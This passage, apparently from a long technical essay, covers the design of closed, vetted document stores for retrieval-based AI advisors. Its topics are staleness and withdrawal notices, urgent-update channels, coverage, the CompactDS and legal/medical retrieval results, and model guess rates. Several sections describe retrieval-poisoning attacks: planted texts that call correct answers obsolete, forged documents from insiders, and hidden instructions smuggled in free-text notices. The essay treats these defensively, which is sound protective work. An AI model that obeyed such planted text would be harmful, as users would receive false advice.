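With p = 5% and λ = 0.02, the date falls 2.6 months after the last check. By then, 19 out of 20 documents will still be correct, so automatically removing every document that reaches its date would discard mostly sound material. It makes more sense to use the date to remind a reviewer, and to label the document as overdue until it is checked.

Computer caches, which keep temporary copies of data, have the same difficulty. Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* that time limits alone are impractical when data must stay very fresh. Operators of a document store can supplement the dates with withdrawal notices, which are signed messages marking a particular document as no longer applicable. These notices can arrive between releases.

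Suppose λ is 0.02, releases come every six months after a one-month review, and weekly notices cover 80% of the documents that go stale. The notices would then cut the stale share of the documents still available from 7.6% to about 1.8%, according to the formula. However, on average, about 6% of the store would be unavailable while waiting for the next release.

Somebody also has to notice that a document has changed. NICE searched for new evidence on COVID-19 every week but took an average of 29 days to publish an update after deciding one was needed. An operator with fewer staff could subscribe to publishers' correction and withdrawal lists, and set the earliest check dates for the most dangerous documents. These steps would have corrected the Minab entry only if somebody had looked at the building again.

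Withdrawal notices, like key revocation lists, can fail to arrive without anyone noticing. The Update Framework's *Security*, a guide to protecting software updates, describes an "indefinite freeze attack", in which someone keeps supplying old files so that a computer never detects newer ones. For an isolated advisor, a forgotten transfer has the same effect as a blocked one. The operators can send a numbered, dated list every week, even when there are no new withdrawals. If the latest list is more than ten days old, the advisor should warn its users.

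The notices should come through a signed channel, separate from the documents. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, some of the planted texts described the right answer as outdated. If the advisor accepted such a statement from any document it retrieved, an attacker could get a correct manual withdrawn by writing that it was obsolete.

### Urgent changes to a frozen store

A channel for urgent updates weakens the guarantee that the store doesn't change between releases. Attackers are also likely to target it, since people using it are in a hurry and may skip the normal checks.

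A fast update channel can get around a slow one, as happened at the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. Customers could choose to run the latest version of its software or one of the two before it. But the company also sent rapid updates with new threat descriptions, which customers couldn't hold back in this way. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a fault in its checking software let through a bad update, which crashed Windows machines. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. It promised more testing, gradual release starting with small groups, and more customer control over when rapid updates arrive.

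Operators can limit the risk by allowing the urgent channel to remove documents but not to add or edit them. A new document would still go through the usual review, so nobody could use the channel to plant a false claim. Operators should also restrict each notice to a document's identifier, a date and a reason from a fixed list, because a free-text explanation that reached the model could contain a hidden instruction.

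Removing documents can still do harm, because someone with the right key could withdraw every honest document on brake fluid and leave only a forged one. Two people should therefore sign each notice, and the software should hold any notice that removes an unusually large number of documents or the last approved source on an important subject. The software should also hide withdrawn documents instead of deleting them, so that a mistaken withdrawal is easy to reverse.

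The advisor also needs a rule for questions that a withdrawn document used to answer. If the document disappears, the model may answer from its training data, which could contain the same outdated advice. It is safer for the advisor to tell the user when the store's document on the subject was withdrawn and that no approved replacement is available yet.

With these limits, operators keep most of what freezing provides. The original snapshot stays intact and its root still matches. On any day, the advisor can read every document in that snapshot except those on the numbered withdrawal list. If the operators log the list's number with each answer, investigators can still reconstruct what the advisor could read.

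## What a closed store leaves out

The second half of the sixth premise concerns gaps in coverage, since a store can be fully up to date and still lack the answer to a question. Coverage depends on the questions as much as on the documents. For example, a store of truck manuals covers nearly all of a mechanic's questions but almost none of a tax adviser's.

### Absent, not found or misused

The answer may be absent from the store, the search may fail to find it, or the model may misuse it. If each share counts only the questions that passed the step before, then:

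share answered correctly from the store = coverage × share found × share used correctly

If the store contains the answer to 90% of questions, the search returns that answer 90% of the time, and the model then uses it correctly 90% of the time, the advisor answers 73% of questions correctly. Restricting the store mainly affects the first step, so an operator who blames every error on the restriction will import unnecessary documents. To find the cause of a particular error, a person can look for the answer in the store by hand. If it is there, the retrieval log shows whether the search returned it. If the search did return it, the error came from the model.

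### CompactDS, a web-sized store on one machine

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built CompactDS, a self-contained store broad enough to compete with web search, and described it in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*. The store holds 639 million documents with about 380 billion words, including web pages, Wikipedia, books, textbooks, academic papers, computer code and posts from question-and-answer forums.

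The researchers started from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept pages from two collections that other groups had already cleaned. They also ran the larger collection through a classifier that scores text for educational value. The filtering cut the web portion from 894 billion words to 172 billion.

Software split the documents into 1.9 billion passages. A fast approximate search picks candidates, and a stronger encoder then compares them with the question more exactly. The index for the fast search fits in 456 gigabytes of memory on a single machine and returns results in under a second, so an operator could run a store of this size on an isolated network.

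Lyu and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on five sets of exam questions covering general knowledge, graduate science, competition mathematics and admissions tests.

| Store | Search | Passages per question | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 48.3 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) only | Approximate | 3 | 48.4 |
| Mathematics only, the best single source | Approximate | 3 | 51.6 |
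| All sources | Approximate | 3 | 52.2 |
| All sources | Approximate | 10 | 53.8 |
| All sources | Approximate, then exact | 10 | 55.1 |

The full store beat the best single source by 3.5 points, but only 0.6 points came from the wider range of documents. The rest came from giving the model more passages and searching more carefully. Breadth matters more to an operator who doesn't know the questions in advance. The mathematics source ranked first among the twelve single sources partly because one of the five tests is a mathematics test. The average score for a single source was only 49.4. PubMed's low score is weak evidence about the quality of its papers, since few of the questions were about medicine.

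Much of the useful material in the store never reached the model. In one experiment, software that knew the correct answers chose the three most helpful passages from the first 100 search results. On three of the test sets, the average score was 55.0 without retrieval, 63.0 with the best ordinary search and 71.2 with the chosen passages. The last figure is probably somewhat too high, because a passage can make the right answer more likely by accident. The results still suggest that many of the remaining errors came from search or from how the model used the passages, and that adding documents would not have fixed them.

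### CompactDS against Google Search

The same model averaged 51.3 with Google Search and 55.1 with CompactDS. Google was slightly ahead on the admissions tests, 59.7 to 58.9. With QwQ 32B, a stronger reasoning model, the two tied at 63.1 on difficult science questions, and Google led 94.0 to 93.2 on 500 mathematics problems, a difference of four problems.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to Google. Many of the pages it found would not load, and the researchers filtered its results more strictly than those from CompactDS, removing any paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question to stop the model from finding the exam online. But without this filter, Google's score on the test where it trailed most would have risen only from 42.8 to 46.4, well below CompactDS at 53.1.

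Web search still had the advantage of finding PDF files, such as lecture notes and worked solutions, which web archives often miss. On the graduate science questions, Google's PDFs alone scored 34.6, compared with 32.4 for the full store. An operator can download such files, but has to know that they exist.

These results are encouraging for a general advisor because they show that a fixed collection can replace live search on some demanding tests, but they don't show that a vetted collection can. Lyu and colleagues filtered for quality, and a forgery written like a textbook would easily pass an educational-value filter. Their store also includes Reddit posts. Reading the whole store at ten minutes per document would take more than 50,000 people a full year.

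The exam questions also have settled answers, so they don't test knowledge of recent events. Retrieval helped the stronger model less, adding 6.8 points to the average for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only 2.4 for the 70-billion-parameter one, whose scores on graduate science fell. A leading model of late 2026 might gain very little from CompactDS on these exams, though it would still need documents for anything its training didn't cover.

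### Legal research tools

Lawyers have used advisors with closed libraries for several years. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put just over 200 legal questions to three commercial products (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without proper citations as incomplete.

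| Product | What it searched | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes, regulations and guides | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes and regulations | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Articles by the company's own lawyers | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Of the three products, Ask Practical Law AI comes closest to a vetted store. More than 650 lawyers wrote and edited its library of over 90,000 resources. Magesh and colleagues attribute the product's many incomplete answers to the limits of that library, which contained articles about legal practice but not cases or statutes. The products may also have used different models and instructions, so the library may not explain the whole difference in incomplete answers.

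The narrow library did not make the remaining answers more reliable. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 45% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 21% of Lexis+ AI's. Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was low because it answered less often.

The other two products could search all the documents they needed, so their errors had other causes. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. It also cited a Missouri law against camping on state land without mentioning that the court in the cited case had struck the law down. Both times, the search found the right document and the model misread it. A reviewer would have been right to approve those decisions for the store.

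These products have changed a lot since 2024. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal products with ChatGPT on 200 questions. The legal products' answers were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT's were 80% accurate. ChatGPT could search the open web, while legal products often search only their own databases. The legal products scored six points higher on citation quality, but ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest information.

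By then, a closed library seems to have reduced these products' accuracy only a little and made their answers easier to check. But the companies that took part may not be typical. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing, and Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication. At least one participant was also a customer of Vals AI.

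### Medical collections

In medicine, the results depend heavily on how well the collection fits the questions. *Evidence-Grounded Subspecialty Reasoning* (2026) reports that a curated collection of guidelines and leading papers outperformed web search on an endocrinology exam. The paper credits the quality of the sources, a search system tuned to clinical relevance, and answers that users could trace to their sources. An operator could use the tuned search on a much larger collection, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving documents out. Exam writers also tend to rely on published guidelines, which favors a collection that contains them.

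A poorly matched store can be worse than none. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) used about 160,000 textbook passages to answer the JAMA set of medical questions. Every retrieval method scored lower than the same model without documents. On a different question set, MedQA, a better-matched medical reference work raised the scores. The textbooks were presumably sound, but when the search can't find an answer, it still returns passages on related subjects, which can steer the model away from an answer it would otherwise have given.

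Pooling sources protects against relying on one that suits the question poorly. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) found that a combined collection won more than 63% of its comparisons with each single source. Among single sources, textbooks did best on exam-style questions and Wikipedia did best on specialised questions in a conversational style. An operator who rejects Wikipedia as too easy to edit may therefore lose the source that best matches how users write.

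### When the store has no answer

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who doesn't exist. The software found a real case brought by a man named Luther, and the model presented it as the judge's work.

Operators can have the software discard passages below a minimum similarity to the question. This helps when a question is outside the store's subjects, but much less when the store covers the subject without containing the answer. The model then has to detect that the answer is missing from the passages. If it does, it can decline or answer from what it learned in training, which included unvetted text.

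Models differ greatly in how readily they decline. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and measures how often they guess when they should admit that they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate, which the company calls the hallucination rate, as:

guess rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial answers + questions not attempted)

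The guessing rate excludes correct answers from both the numerator and the denominator. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

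A model can know a great deal and still have a high guess rate. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67 (correct answers minus wrong ones). It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, which is more than half of those it failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly but gave wrong answers to only 4% or 5%. Neither model has learned an organisation's private procedures in training, so for questions about them, the guess rate matters more than general knowledge.

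Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, and the model hasn't learned from its training the answer to any question the store doesn't cover. The expected number of invented answers is then 1,000 × (1 − coverage) × guess rate.

| Guess rate | Coverage 80% | Coverage 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8 | 2 |
| 11% | 22 | 6 |
| 50% | 100 | 25 |
| 59% | 118 | 30 |

In this example, switching from the model that guesses most to the one that guesses least prevents more invented answers than raising coverage from 80% to 95%. It may also take much less work than vetting thousands more documents.

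The real figures could be quite different, because Artificial Analysis tests recall, without giving the models documents or telling them to answer only from a store. That instruction might make them decline more often, while almost relevant passages might encourage them to guess. Operators should measure the rate on their own system, using questions whose answers they have removed from the store.

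If the advisor too often declines a question because the store has no document on it, the user may ask an ordinary chatbot on another computer, where none of the store's protections apply. As a compromise, the advisor can answer from the model's training under a clear warning. In the test by Vals AI, ChatGPT sometimes said that it could not find a particular law or judgment and then answered from its own knowledge, which could earn it partial marks.

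Operators can also log the questions the advisor declines and use them to decide what to import next. But the log will make coverage look better than it is if users learn which subjects the store lacks and stop asking about them. A sample of questions from people who haven't used the advisor would give a fairer estimate of coverage. If the store can answer 80 of 100 randomly sampled questions, its true coverage is probably between about 72% and 88%.

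### Dissenting evidence

Some omissions lead the advisor to give a misleading answer instead of refusing. Suppose six sound studies of a drug found a benefit and four found none, but a curator admits only the six positive studies, which a guideline cites. The advisor then reports that the drug works and cites genuine, properly signed papers, without indicating that other studies found no benefit.

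Checking the answer against the same store won't reveal the problem. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) labels medical claims as "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" or "ambiguous". A claim is ambiguous when the retrieved passages conflict, which the paper says is common in medicine. In the drug example, a checker with all ten studies should label the claim ambiguous, but one with only the curator's six would label it supported.

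This can happen even when the curator is unbiased. Many reasonable admission rules, such as accepting only official guidance or highly cited papers, favour the established view. They can also give one person a lot of influence. *Demo* (2025), which compares six ways of building a document collection on long COVID, relied on one specialist physician's expertise for its curated versions. One of these consisted of the 110 references in a published guideline. Adding those references to a store that already holds the guideline would give more detail but could not show what the guideline's authors had overlooked.

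An insider can exploit the same weakness without forging anything, by rejecting documents that support an inconvenient answer. Hashes and signatures can't reveal this because they cover only what is in the store. Operators can reduce the risk by logging each rejection with the reviewer's name and reason, and having a second person check a sample of the rejected documents. They could also ask specialists who disagree with the official guidance to nominate its best critics.

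Another approach lets users partly control the range of sources. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) describes an advisor for doctors who treat long COVID. The advisor always searches eight expert consensus documents. By default it also searches research papers, clinical trial records and regularly updated reviews, but the doctor can turn any of these off. These additional sources may contain dissent that the eight documents lack, along with more of the errors that vetting is meant to remove.

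### Fewer documents to contradict a false one

A smaller store also gives a forged document less competition. If m independent honest documents address a question and the curator admits each with probability a, then:

chance that the store contains none of them = (1 − a)^m

With eight such documents, a curator who has a 30% chance of admitting each one will exclude all eight about 6% of the time, and a curator who has a 10% chance will do so 43% of the time. If a forgery gets into the second curator's store, there is a substantial chance that no document there contradicts it. The real chance may be higher, because a rule that excludes one commentary will often exclude the others too.

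The restriction lowers the chance that a forged document enters the store but raises the chance that it works once inside, so it helps overall only if the first effect is larger. Poisoning tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest how large the second effect could be. Adding many correct texts to the store cut the success rates of three attacks by 77% to 95%. If a strict admission policy removed that much correct text, its checks would have to stop 77% to 95% of forgeries to keep the overall risk from rising.

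That comparison is probably too harsh on restricted stores, which usually keep some correct documents on each subject. An open collection also lets an attacker plant any number of texts. Refusing unsigned documents stops nearly all outsiders, so the restriction should still give much better protection against them. It is less effective against insiders with valid keys, because a smaller store has fewer genuine documents to compete with their forgeries.

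Operators can limit this loss by requiring at least two or three independent sources on any subject where a wrong answer could kill someone. Manuals whose brake setting comes from the same bulletin count as one source.

### Narrow advisors

Supporters of restricted stores can reply that most advisors don't need to know everything. An advisor for the mechanics of one type of truck may need only a few hundred manuals and bulletins, which a small team could read in full and keep current. Its coverage could be close to complete, and the team could include several independent sources on each important subject.

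A well-chosen specialist store is easier to vet than a general one, and some of the CompactDS results show that it can also give better answers. On the competition mathematics test, the mathematics source alone scored 52.7, compared with 50.3 for all the sources together under the same search settings. The extra documents apparently lowered the score.

The reply is weaker when users' questions go beyond what the store covers. In the Vals AI study, 14 questions involved the laws of more than one jurisdiction, and average scores on these were 14 points lower than on the rest. Only ChatGPT, with its access to the open web, did equally well on both. Fourteen questions are too few to be conclusive, and the lawyers tested for comparison also did worse on them. But a mechanic could easily ask whether a cleaning solvent damages brake seals, and the answer may be in the solvent's safety sheet rather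 than in any truck manual.

Ask Practical Law AI had the same problem on a larger scale. A library of practical guides may serve its intended purpose well, but Thomson Reuters marketed the tool for general legal research, and Magesh and colleagues tested it for that use. An operator who builds a narrow store should list its subjects on the screen where users type their questions, and test the advisor with questions just outside those subjects.
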